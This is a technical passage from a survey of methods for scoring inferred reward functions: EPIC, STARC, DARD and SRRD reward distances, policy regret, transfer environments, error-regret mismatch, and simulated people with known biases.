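In the main experiment, a simulated point had to get around a wall to a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards in four ways: by regression on reward labels, from comparisons of trajectories, and with two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and an imitating policy against each other. The reward in one version depended only on states, and in the other it also depended on actions. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall in a different place. They also wrote a fifth reward,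 Mirage, designed to make the distances misleading. It matches the true reward except near a remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random coverage | EPIC distance, mixed coverage | True return, original maze | True return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
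| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance clearly separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, and this held in a maze that wasn't used to learn the rewards or calculate the distance. The evidence for finer distinctions is weaker. In the new maze, the reward learned from comparisons led to a better return than the reward learned by regression, despite its larger distance. It even led to a better return than the true reward, so some of the variation in returns must come from the training of the policies. Four learned rewards in two clusters are too few to show whether a reward at a distance of 0.04 is reliably better than one at 0.07, and two plausible human models might differ by that little.

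The imitating policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. The rewards were adequate for the steps those policies took, but a policy trained from scratch on them took other steps and failed. Evaluating the rewards by the imitating policies' scores would have missed this problem in both.

The measured distance can depend heavily on coverage, as Mirage shows. An agent moving at random rarely reaches the remote spot, so under random coverage Mirage looked closer to the truth than any of the learned rewards. Coverage from an expert policy was even more misleading, giving a distance of just 0.00005, because the expert heads straight for the goal. Mixing the two policies took the agent past the wall and then off the direct path, and the distance rose to 0.40. The four learned rewards, however, ranked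 the same under all three coverage distributions, and each one's distance varied by less than a factor of two. Broad coverage is a sensible precaution, but Gleave and colleagues also warn against making it so broad that most of the weight falls on impossible steps.

### What EPIC guarantees

EPIC comes with an upper limit on policy regret. If $G_R(\pi)$ is the true return of a policy, and $\pi^*_R$ and $\pi^*_{\hat R}$ are the best policies under the true and inferred rewards, then

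$$G_R(\pi^*_R)-G_R(\pi^*_{\hat R})\le\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

$\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward. $K$ measures how well the coverage distribution matches the two policies. It must be large enough that, for every step, $K$ times the step's coverage probability is at least the probability that either policy takes that step at any given time. If the coverage leaves out a step that one of the policies takes, no finite $K$ is large enough and the theorem guarantees nothing, so the tiny distance for Mirage under expert coverage doesn't contradict it.

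The bound holds in any environment that meets the coverage condition, including ones the experimenter has never seen, but it is very loose. With uniform coverage, $K$ can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is 200 for a problem the size of Chan and colleagues', with 10 states and 2 actions. No policy can lose more than twice the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$, so if $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is about as large as the largest reward, the bound is informative only at distances below about 0.0006. The theorem shows that regret approaches zero as the distance does, but at distances like those in the maze, only experiments can show how much regret to expect.

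EPIC has no matching lower limit on regret, and Gleave and colleagues argue that no reward distance can have one for all environments. If an environment moves the agent to a random state no matter what the agent does, all policies earn the same, so regret is zero even for a completely wrong reward.

### STARC, and bounds from both sides

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, obtain bounds in both directions by tying the distance to one environment. Let $J_1$ be the expected return under the true reward and $J_2$ the expected return under the inferred one. Suppose someone switches from policy $\pi_1$ to policy $\pi_2$ because the inferred reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly. Worst-case regret is the most true return that such a switch can lose, as a share of the gap between the best and worst true returns that any policy can earn:

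$$W(R_1,R_2)=\max_{J_2(\pi_2)\ge J_2(\pi_1)}\frac{J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)}{J_1^{\text{best}}-J_1^{\text{worst}}}$$

Worst-case regret covers all such switches, while policy regret covers only the one from the policy that is best under the true reward to the policy that is best under the inferred reward.

A distance $d$ is sound if there is a constant $U$ such that the worst-case regret $W$ satisfies $W\le U\,d$ for every pair of rewards, so a small distance guarantees a small $W$. It is complete if there is a positive constant $L$ such that $W\ge L\,d$ for every pair, so a large distance guarantees a large $W$. A distance that is sound but not complete could give a harmless error a bad score. (The full definitions also deal with rewards that rate all policies equally.)

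The STARC recipe has three steps: canonicalise, normalise, measure. The canonical form must remove shaping and also any movement of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that keeps their average. One such form uses a fixed reference policy $\pi$, for example one that acts at random, and its value function $V^\pi$, which gives the expected return from each state:

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V^\pi(S')-V^\pi(s)\big]$$

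This is how much better someone would do by taking action $a$ once and then following the reference policy than by following that policy from the start. Normalising divides the canonical reward by its length, which removes scale. The last step is to compare the two normalised rewards using any ordinary measure of distance. Different choices at each step give different members of the STARC family.

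In the two-option version of case A, a random choice is worth 1.5 under the true rewards and 0.75 under the inferred ones, so the canonical rewards are (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, −0.25). Once normalised, these point in opposite directions, and the straight-line distance between them is 2, the maximum. In case B the distance is 0. With the third option added, the distances are 0.70 in case A and 1.32 in case B, twice the EPIC figures. Case A also shows how worst-case regret differs from policy regret. The observer would correctly pick the reward of 3, so policy regret is zero, but would also choose an immediate reward of 1 over a later reward of 2, which loses half the gap between the best and worst options.

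Skalse and colleagues prove that all STARC distances are sound and complete, and that any other distance with both properties agrees with them up to constant factors. They conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC. This conclusion is of limited use for ranking human models, because agreement up to constant factors still allows two STARC distances to disagree about which of two inferred rewards is closer to the truth.

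They also prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete in this sense. To disprove soundness, they take two opposite rewards, shrink them, and add to both a large component that has no effect on any policy's return but dominates the correlation. For example, suppose actions $a$ and $b$ each lead to one of two outcomes with equal probability. The true reward gives 101 and −99 for the two outcomes of $a$, an average of 1, and zero for both outcomes of $b$. The inferred reward gives 99 and −101 for $a$, an average of −1, and also zero for $b$. The best action is $a$ under the true reward and $b$ under the inferred one, so an observer who optimizes the inferred reward picks the worst action under the true reward. But with equal weights on the four outcomes, the correlation is 0.9999 and the Pearson distance is 0.007. The STARC canonical form averages the outcomes first, which makes the two rewards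 opposites.

This does not contradict EPIC's bound, which multiplies the distance by the size of the reward rather than by the amount of return at stake. In the example, the bound allows a loss of at least 16 points in a problem where no policy can lose more than 1. Skalse and colleagues extend the bound from optimal policies to every pair of policies, but argue that the loss should be compared with the gap between the best and worst policies. For a recovery study they are surely right, since losing 1 point matters much more when 1 point is at stake than when 100 are.

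A counterexample to EPIC's completeness uses two rewards that are zero except for one action in one state. The first reward pays 1 if the action leads to a particular next state and a small positive amount if it leads to a different one, and the second swaps these payments. Under either reward, a policy is better the more it takes that action, so both rewards rank all policies the same way whatever the dynamics. The EPIC distance between them is still greater than zero.

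Skalse and colleagues also measured how well 223 variants of these distances track policy regret. They generated random decision processes with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same type of norm. Changing that norm to a sum of absolute values raised the STARC figure to 0.873. Keeping EPIC's canonical form but using a pair of norms that depend on the single largest value lowered the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052, so the choice of norms can matter far more than the choice between EPIC and STARC. STARC's canonical form still did better than EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and distance that they tried with both.

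Random pairs of rewards are not a good model of the errors in a recovery study. For example, an observer who overlooks impatience always underrates delayed rewards, and this experiment does not show how well each distance tracks regret for such systematic errors.

In larger environments the experimenter has to estimate a STARC distance from samples, and noise inflates the estimate. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of itself, where the correct answer is 0. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but 0.90 would look like a serious error without the shaped reward for comparison.

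### Impossible steps and missing steps

EPIC's averages over impossible steps cause trouble when the inferred reward is a neural network. Such a network gives some number for a robot that teleports across a room, but nothing in its training data bears on that number. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore replace the random destinations with states that a model of the environment predicts. Their distance, DARD, uses the canonical form

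$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

where $S'$ is a state that the agent could reach from $s$, and $S''$ one that it could reach from $s'$. The comparison then uses the same Pearson distance as EPIC.

To isolate the problem, Wulfe and colleagues designed a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible steps and is random noise on impossible ones. In a task where an agent steers between bouncing balls, policies trained on this reward did at least as well as policies trained on the true one. The distance between the two rewards was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD.

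Rewards learned from data showed a similar pattern in a robot-arm task. The policy trained on a reward learned by regression earned 82.3 per episode, and the one trained on a reward learned from simulated preferences earned 32.8. Yet the preference-based reward was slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC, at 0.165 against 0.182. DARD ranked the two correctly, with the preference-based reward at 0.064 and the regression reward at 0.050, but the gap in distance gives little idea of the gap in performance.

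DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same after learning, so it lacks EPIC's protection against changes in the environment. Wulfe and colleagues also found it unreliable when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as with a smooth reward and short time steps, because small errors in the reward model then dominate the comparison. Skalse and colleagues note that DARD has no proven regret bound and can still depend on impossible transitions, since its last term pairs $S'$ with an $S''$ that the agent may not be able to reach from $S'$. In their counterexample, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Every policy earns the same reward, but DARD assigns a nonzero distance between two reward functions because they differ on transitions that can't happen.

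These faults matter less when the reward has a few interpretable parameters, as in Chan and colleagues' simulations. Such a reward usually has a meaningful value even for a step that never occurs.

A different problem arises when the experimenter has reward values for only some of the steps. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 combinations of start, action and destination, but an agent that can move only to neighbouring squares will see at most about 400. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) tested how missing steps affect EPIC. They took a constant reward in a world of eight states, shaped it at random 1,000 times and calculated the canonical value of one step each time. Shaping should not change this value, and with all the steps available its standard deviation was 0. The standard deviation rose to 2.84 with about a third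 of the steps missing and to 7.36 with about 77% missing, because the usual estimate divides by the number of steps there would be with full coverage instead of the number available.

Their own distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), builds its averages from steps that are likely to be in the sample. If $\bar R(X\to Y)$ is the average reward for steps from states in $X$ to states in $Y$, the canonical form is

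$$\begin{aligned}C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')&+\gamma\big[\bar R(s'\to S_1)-\bar R(S_3\to S_4)\big]-\bar R(s\to S_2)\\&+\gamma\big[\bar R(S_3\to S_6)-\bar R(S_2\to S_6)\big]\\&+\gamma^2\big[\bar R(S_1\to S_5)-\bar R(S_4\to S_5)\big]\end{aligned}$$

$S_1$ contains states that follow $s'$, and $S_2$ contains states that follow $s$. $S_3$ contains the starting states of all the sampled steps, and $S_4$ contains the states that follow them. $S_5$ follows $S_1$, and $S_6$ follows $S_2$. Some shaping remains after the first line of averages, and the other terms cancel it. Only the averages from $S_3$ to $S_6$ and from $S_4$ to $S_5$ pair states that need not follow one another, and the sample will usually contain at least some of those pairs.

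Nyanhongo and colleagues derive upper limits on the shaping that remains, relative to the size of the rewards. SRRD's limit is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's if hardly any of the steps that follow the dynamics are missing. A smaller upper limit doesn't prove that the actual error is smaller, but simulations on a 20 × 20 grid agree with the ranking. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the sample covered less than 10% of the possible steps, and EPIC did almost as badly as a plain correlation with no canonical form. SRRD came much closer to the correct distance of zero.

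They then used the distances to identify agents. In each of seven domains, including a strategy game and hospital records, they inferred rewards from the behaviour of several agents and labelled each new reward according to the known rewards nearest to it. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of domain and reward type, and more accurate than DARD in 24. In the hospital data, with maximum entropy inference, SRRD was 60.2% accurate, EPIC 59.1% and DARD 53.9%.

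Among the four papers, this experiment comes closest to comparing human models, since it includes rewards from several inference methods. But identifying an agent requires only that the method infers similar rewards each time it is applied to that agent. In case A, an observer who assumes no discounting infers 0.5 every time, which would be enough to identify the person even though the true value is 2.

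### Using the distances to compare human models

None of these four papers uses a reward distance to test which human model best recovers the true reward. Gleave and colleagues learned their rewards from data produced by a program with access to the true reward, and Wulfe and colleagues generated preferences from true returns, so neither experiment varied the bias in the behaviour or what the inference algorithm assumed about that bias. Skalse and Abate use STARC distances to state their theorems about misspecified human models, but the theorems don't measure how far actual estimates fall from a known reward. The evidence that these distances predict how well a trained policy behaves therefore comes from reward errors that weren't caused by a wrong human model.

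Bayesian inference produces a posterior rather than a single reward, and the papers leave open how to measure its distance from the true reward. Suppose that in the two-option version of case A, the posterior gives equal probability to 0.5 and 2. Their average, 1.25, ranks the later reward correctly, so the distance from the average reward to the truth is 0. The average of the two distances is 0.5. The distance from the average reward is the right measure for an observer who acts on that average, but the average distance better reflects how much the observer has learned. Two studies that chose different measures could report different distances for the same posterior.

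A distance that ignores scale also misses errors of scale that matter. In case B, with two options, the EPIC distance is 0 even though the observer infers a value of 1.5 for the later option and the true value is 6. Suppose we add a fee of 1, in the same units, for waiting. The later option is then worth 5, far more than the immediate option's 1, but the observer values it at 0.5 and advises against waiting. The same problem can arise when someone adds a known cost to an inferred reward or sums the inferred rewards of several people.

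Ignoring constant shifts is risky in tasks that can end early, such as Knox and colleagues' delivery task, where a shift of 2 makes endless driving the best policy. If the coverage includes only an ordinary step, an arrival and a collision, the Pearson distance between the original and shifted rewards is 0. Adding the time after the task ends as a fourth event, with a reward of 0 in both versions, raises the distance only to 0.012. These small distances don't contradict EPIC's theorem, because its bound grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. But a researcher who saw a score of 0.012 would probably conclude that the inference had succeeded.

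Finally, shaping is sure to leave a person's choices unchanged only if they plan optimally with the same discount factor. In case A, waiting gives no reward for two steps and then a reward of 2. Shaping without discounting can move that reward to the first step, which leaves the total unchanged, and EPIC with a discount factor of 1 assigns the two versions a distance of 0. But a person who halves the value of a reward for each step of delay values waiting at 0.5 in the original version and 2 in the shaped one. The same human model then predicts that this person waits 38% of the time under the original reward and 73% under the shaped one. Researchers therefore have to check these predictions separately if they plan to use an inferred reward to predict people's choices, and not only to choose the best policy for them.

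## Policy regret: scoring a reward by the behaviour it produces

People usually infer a reward in order to act on it, so an obvious score is the amount of true reward they lose by doing so. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy under the true reward, and let $\pi^*_R$ and $\pi^*_{\hat R}$ be the best policies under the true and inferred rewards. Policy regret is

$$\text{regret}=J_R(\pi^*_R)-J_R(\pi^*_{\hat R})$$

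In case A, the observer who assumes no discounting infers 0.5 for the later reward, so takes the immediate reward of 1 and misses the later reward of 2. The regret is 1. In case B, the observer infers 1.5, waits and receives 6. The regret is 0, even though the parameter error is three times as large as in case A.

### Infer, plan, score

Knox and colleagues follow the standard procedure. They infer a reward from behaviour, use value iteration to find the best policy for it, and calculate that policy's average return under the true reward. Value iteration repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, until the values settle.

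The inferred reward may make several actions equally good, and regret then depends on how the planner breaks the tie. Knox and colleagues choose at random among the tied actions, so a reward of zero at every step scores the same as random behaviour. If the planner always took the first action on its list, that reward could score better or worse by luck.

If the inference produces a posterior, the policy with the highest expected return is the best one for the posterior's average reward. With the case A posterior split equally between 0.5 and 2, the observer therefore waits and loses nothing. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes this option and a stricter one, which requires the regret to be below a small limit with high posterior probability.

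The accuracy of these probabilities depends on the human model. In the earlier example with four candidate values and 80 choices, the observer who assumes no discounting puts the probability that waiting is the better option at about 1 in 22,000. The observer would report almost no expected regret, but the actual regret is 1. A comparison of human models therefore has to calculate regret under the known true reward, not under each model's posterior.

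### Normalised return and the 0.9 threshold

Regret is in the units of the true reward, so a loss of 5 could be trivial in one task and total in another. Normalised return puts tasks on a common scale:

$$\frac{J_R(\pi^*_{\hat R})-J_R(\pi_{\text{random}})}{J_R(\pi^*_R)-J_R(\pi_{\text{random}})}$$

A random policy scores 0, an optimal policy scores 1, and a policy worse than random has a negative score. (Knox and colleagues print the formula with only the optimal return in the denominator, but they also state that optimal policies score 1, which generally requires the version above.)

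They call a policy near-optimal if it scores above 0.9, meaning it loses less than a tenth of the gap between random and optimal behaviour. This threshold is a convention, and it is less strict when a random policy does worse. Suppose the best delivery route earns 40 points and random driving earns −60. A plan that wastes nine steps, at a point each, earns 31 and passes. If random driving earned −960, a plan that earned −59 would also pass.

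Counting how often each human model passes the threshold also does little to distinguish the models once there is plenty of data. In 100 random grid worlds, Knox and colleagues had the partial-return model and the regret preference model each learn from preferences it had generated itself. With 3,000 preferences, both models passed in 88 worlds and both failed in one. Only one model passed in the other 11, and in eight of those it was the regret preference model. With three preferences, only one model passed in 30 worlds, and in 20 of those it was the regret preference model. A researcher who used only the larger datasets could conclude that the choice of model hardly matters. In Knox and colleagues' delivery task with human participants, both models likewise always passed with the largest datasets, but their average returns still differed.

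Averaging the scores avoids the threshold but gives disasters a lot of weight. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, note that a policy that never finishes its task can score −1,000 or −10,000. They regard those two results as similar failures, so when they plot averages, they raise every score below −1 to −1. This is sensible, but it also gives a policy slightly worse than −1 the same score as one that never stops losing points. Reporting the share of disasters alongside the average would distinguish the two.

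### A planner without the person's bias

The planner that turns the inferred reward into behaviour should not have the person's bias, because the aim is to test whether the inference recovered what the person wants. In the delayed-reward example, a planner that halved a reward's value for each step of delay would give misleading results in both cases.

| Assumed human model | Inferred $\theta$ | Regret, planner without discounting | Regret, planner that halves values |
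|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, correct discounting | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Case A, no discounting | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Case B, correct discounting | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Case B, no discounting | 1.5 | 0 | 5 |

In case A, the biased planner hides the advantage of the correct human model. It values a later reward of 2 at only 0.5, so it takes the immediate 1 even when the inference is perfect. In case B, the biased planner creates a difference that would not appear with an unbiased planner, because it values the inferred 1.5 at 0.375 and gives up a true reward of 6.

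An unbiased planner can do better than the person who supplied the data. Bajgar and colleagues point this out for Boltzmann-rational experts, who sometimes choose worse actions. In case B, the person waits 62% of the time and earns 4.11 on average, while the observer always waits and earns 6, despite using the wrong human model. In case A, the person earns 1.38 on average and the observer earns only 1. Copying the person is therefore a useful baseline, because inferring a reward is harmful if it leads to worse results than copying.

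If the aim is to predict people rather than help them, the planner should include their bias. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of commuters who choose new routes after a train line closes. The paper assumes that people choose noisily, as in the maximum causal entropy model, and uses the same model to predict behaviour in the changed environment. Its regret therefore measures how far the prediction falls short of what such a person would do, and a low value doesn't show that the predicted behaviour is good for the person.

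### Regret after the environment changes

An observer who knows a person's reward can make a new plan when circumstances change, rather than only copy the person's policy. Suppose the immediate option in the delayed-reward example becomes worth 3, and the observer knows this. The observer still relies on the value of the later reward that they inferred from the person's original choices.

| | Regret with an immediate reward of 1 (original environment) | Regret with an immediate reward of 3 (transfer environment) |
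|---|---|---|
| Case A: true $\theta$ 2, inferred 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Case B: true $\theta$ 6, inferred 1.5 | 0 | 3 |

In case B the observer now takes the 3 and misses the 6. In case A taking the 3 is correct, so the bad estimate causes no loss. The change reverses which case looks worse. Normalised return would also hide the size of the losses, since it is −1 for both the loss of 1 and the loss of 3, because each time the observer takes the worse of two options.

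The original environment tests only whether the observer puts the later reward on the correct side of 1, so in case B, estimates of 1.01 and 600 would both have zero regret. A transfer environment helps only if such errors would change a decision there, and one can be hard to find. Tran and colleagues tested their method in three simulated domains but measured transfer in only one, a recommender system whose users tire of topics they see too often. In the other two, a navigation task and a driving task, the agents' ordinary behaviour already covered the features that mattered for the reward, so plausible changes to the dynamics did not provide a clean test.

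In the recommender system, Tran and colleagues gradually removed each user's favourite genre from the options. When nothing was removed, their method, which pools data from many users, had close competition from the established method IQ-Learn and from a program that copied users' choices. The copying program fell behind as the options changed. Normalised return fell by 17.1 percentage points for IQ-Learn, and by 17.6 for a method that fits each user separately, for every extra 10 percentage points of time that the new policies spent in situations where a user had never been observed. The pooling method showed no clear change (a rise of 2.6 points, 95% interval −3.2 to 8.3). All the simulated users followed the assumed human model, so the differences reflect how each method copes with missing data. A wrong human model could produce a similar pattern, in which competing models seem equally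 good until the environment changes.

### When reward error and regret disagree

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies error-regret mismatch, where a learned reward has a small average error on the data but still produces a policy with high regret. The mismatch arises because the average error weights each situation by how often it occurs in the data, while a planner looks for the situations with the highest inferred reward, however rare they are.

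For example, suppose the best of many options is worth 1, and an option worth 0 makes up 1% of the data. The inferred reward is correct except that it gives the worthless option a value of 2. The average absolute error is 0.02, but the planner picks the worthless option, so the regret is 1, the full value of the best option. If the worthless option made up 0.01% of the data, the average error would fall to 0.0002 and the regret would still be 1.

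Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret for a fixed data distribution that covers everything. In the example, if every option makes up at least 1% of the data, an average error below 0.01 rules out a loss of 1, because a loss that large requires the errors on the chosen option and the best option to add up to at least 1, which would make the average error at least 0.01. But for any fixed level of error, however low, some data distributions allow high regret. They also find that similar problems remain when the planner is penalised for moving away from a reference policy, as is common when training language models. The Mirage reward, which had a tiny EPIC distance under random coverage but led to bad policies, is a practical example.

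The opposite mismatch, in which an observer is very uncertain about a reward but still knows what to do, is also common. Bajgar and colleagues give an example in which one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the alternative is worth 1. Learning which value is correct would improve the reward estimate but would not change the decision.

They show the consequences in an experiment on active learning, where the algorithm chooses the situations in which it sees the expert act. One of their methods chooses the situation expected to reveal most about the reward, and another chooses the one expected to reveal most about the current policy's regret, with more weight on states that the policy visits often. They compared these with earlier methods on a 10 × 10 grid with an unknown random reward in every square and only two possible starting squares. An earlier method that looks for states with a high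 risk of regret reduced uncertainty about the reward (the entropy of the posterior) about as well as the reward-focused method. Both did worse on regret than the weighted method, which reached zero true regret within 50 queries. Without the weighting, the regret-focused method was no better than those two, so the gain came from giving less weight to parts of the grid that the policy rarely visits.

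On an 8 × 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the reward-focused and regret-focused methods performed about equally well on both scores. The two scores agree more when the task makes most of the reward relevant. The experiments used 16 random grids of each type and an expert who followed the assumed Boltzmann model with a known rationality constant, so they compare ways of choosing data rather than human models. They still show that a ranking can depend on whether the researcher scores knowledge of the reward or the behaviour it produces.

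### How the planner affects the result

The definition of regret assumes that the planner finds the best policy for the inferred reward. In large environments researchers have to train a policy instead, so the score also depends on the training method.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this for policy gradient, the usual method of training language models with rewards. In their simplest setting, the score that determines an output's probability changes at a rate of

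$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of output $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the current average reward. An output with a mediocre reward can therefore gain ground faster than the best output if it is much more common at the start.

Suppose the best output is worth 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one is worth 0.6 and has a probability of 30%, and the rest are worth nothing. The average reward is 0.19, so the rate is 0.008 for the best output and 0.123 for the mediocre one. If the reward function wrongly values the mediocre output at 0, the average falls to 0.01 and only the best output gains. Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre outputs can delay training for arbitrarily long, so an error like this can make the true reward rise faster than training on the true reward would.

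They also prove that errors on very unlikely outputs make almost no difference over a limited period of training. This result doesn't apply to the example of the worthless option, because the exact planner there finds the option however rare it is. The same inferred reward could therefore have high regret with an exact planner and low regret after a short period of training. With an exact planner, no error can be beneficial, because the true reward already has zero regret.

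A planner can also fail with the correct reward if its model of the environment's dynamics is wrong. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) reports catastrophic planning failures in this case, and much better performance with rewards trained to compensate for the model's flaws. With such a planner, a human model that recovers the true reward could score worse than one whose errors happen to offset the planner's.

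The starting point of training can also matter. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, studies "relearning failures", in which a learned reward fails when researchers reuse it to train a new policy from scratch. The AIRL rewards in the EPIC maze experiment failed in this way.

Exact planning in a small environment avoids most of these difficulties, so Tran and colleagues measured transfer in the recommender system. When exact planning is impossible, researchers can train policies on the true reward in the same way and use their returns as a baseline. If those policies also do badly, the poor results are at least partly due to the planner.

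### An optimal advantage mistaken for a reward

Even when planning is exact and regret is zero, the inferred function may not be the reward. The 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues examines a case in which people follow the regret preference model but the observer assumes the partial-return model. Both models put a difference between two sums into the same logistic formula. In the partial-return model the sums are of rewards, and in the regret preference model they are of optimal advantages:

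$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the best expected return from state $s$. The optimal advantage is zero for a best action, and for any other action it is negative by the amount of expected return lost. An observer who fits the partial-return model to these preferences therefore learns an approximation of the optimal advantage and mistakes it for the reward.

An agent in a long corridor with a door at one end receives a true reward of −1 for each step, in either direction, until it reaches the door. The optimal advantage is 0 for a step towards the door and −2 for a step away, because a step away wastes one step and requires another to undo it. The two functions have very different values, but a planner given either one as its reward heads for the door.

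Knox and colleagues prove that planning with the optimal advantage as the reward gives the same optimal policies as the true reward, whatever discount factor the planner uses. The largest optimal advantage in every state is exactly zero, so no policy can collect more than zero in total, and a policy that always takes a zero-valued action achieves this. The optimal advantage is also a helpful form of potential shaping, because the best action in each state has the highest immediate reward. In simulations, a learning agent needed less experience with the optimal advantage than with the true reward, even when the advantage had been learned from preferences.

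The result can fail when the largest learned value in some state isn't zero, which is likely with real data. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change the predicted preferences between segments of equal length, so the learned values may all be too high or too low. In the corridor, a step towards the door and a step back earn −2 in total. If every value is too high by more than 1, this loop has a positive return and the planner walks back and forth forever.

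An error in the other direction can make a planner stop too early. Suppose a robot can circle a room forever without penalty, and leaving carries a penalty of 5. The optimal advantage is 0 for circling and −5 for leaving. If every learned value is too low by 0.1, each step of circling adds a penalty of 0.1. The total grows without limit, so a planner that doesn't discount leaves immediately. A robot that took the action with the highest learned value in each state would keep circling, because a constant shift does not change the order of the actions.

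Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 90 small grid worlds, with 1,080 learning runs. They compared two methods, planning with the learned function as the reward and taking the action with the highest learned value. These performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best return from any loop correctly predicted which method would do better. Planning did better when that return was positive and the truly best policy never ended the task, or when it was negative and the truly best policy did end the task. In the other two runs, both methods were close to optimal.

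Including segments that continue after the task has ended, with the reward there fixed at zero, partly fixes the problem. This moved the largest value in each state closer to zero, but Knox and colleagues warn that a bias towards or against ending the task often remains. They suggest that the mistake's mild consequences may explain why methods based on partial return, including those used to fine-tune ChatGPT, work so well even though people don't seem to judge by partial return. The fine-tuning methods treat each response as a separate choice and aim for the highest learned value, which is the right way to use an optimal advantage.

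Low regret is therefore weak evidence that the assumed human model is correct. A change in the environment can expose a wrong model. Suppose a driver has two roads to a destination, and a barrier now blocks the shorter one. With the true reward of −1 per step, a planner takes the longer road. The optimal advantage computed before the barrier appeared still gives 0 for driving forward along the shorter road, even at the barrier, where driving forward no longer moves the car. A planner that uses this advantage as its reward drives to the barrier and pushes against it forever, because it receives no penalty for doing so.

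A STARC distance calculated in the original environment would be zero despite this problem, because there the optimal advantage differs from the true reward only by shaping and by averaging over the outcomes of each action. EPIC would generally give a distance above zero, because it also compares steps that the original environment doesn't allow, such as driving forward but staying in place.

### Regret across many environments

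Regret counts only errors that lead to worse behaviour. If an inferred reward will guide decisions in one known environment, a reward distance may penalise a human model for errors that do no harm there. The argument for using a reward distance anyway is that people often infer a reward because they expect circumstances to change, and regret in one environment can miss errors that will matter later.

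Averaging regret over many environments brings the two closer together. In the delayed-reward example, let the immediate option be worth $x$. The observer chooses wrongly only if $x$ lies between the inferred and true values of the later reward, and then loses the difference between $x$ and the true value. If $x$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, the average regret is

$$\frac{1}{8}\int_{\hat\theta}^{\theta}(\theta-x)\,dx=\frac{(\theta-\hat\theta)^2}{16}$$

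This is the squared parameter error divided by 16. It comes to 0.14 in case A and 1.27 in case B, so the estimate with zero regret in the original environment is nine times worse on average.

The result depends on the range of environments. If $x$ is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, the average regret is 1 in case A and 0 in case B. Researchers who use transfer environments to compare human models should therefore choose the environments before seeing the scores, and should include some in which the errors they expect would change a decision. If the person may be impatient, the environments should vary in the value of the immediate option as well as the length of the delay.

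## Simulated people with known biases

In a simulated recovery study, the experimenter sets both the person's bias and the true reward. Chan and colleagues give two reasons for simulating people. Experimenters can't choose a real person's bias, because people have a mixture of biases, some of which nobody has described yet. They also can't observe a real person's reward. They could ask the person about it, but they would need a model of human behavior to interpret the answers, and if that model were wrong, they might never be able to detect the mistake from the data.

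### Altering the Bellman update

Most of these simulated people run a modified version of value iteration, in which each round applies the Bellman update:

$$V_{i+1}(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

For each action, the planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state and averages over the possible next states. The highest of these averages becomes the new value of the state. Chan and colleagues create a biased person by changing only one part of this calculation.

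For example, people often overestimate their control over chance events. To simulate this, the planner replaces the true probabilities with

$$P_n(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)^n}{\sum_{s''}P(s''\mid s,a)^n}$$

When $n$ is above 1, likely outcomes seem even likelier. If a move succeeds 90% of the time, a person with $n=3$ plans as though it succeeded 99.9% of the time. A different change distorts the reward:

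$$f_c(r)=\begin{cases}\log(1+r)&\text{if } r\ge 0\\-c\log(1+|r|)&\text{if } r<0\end{cases}$$

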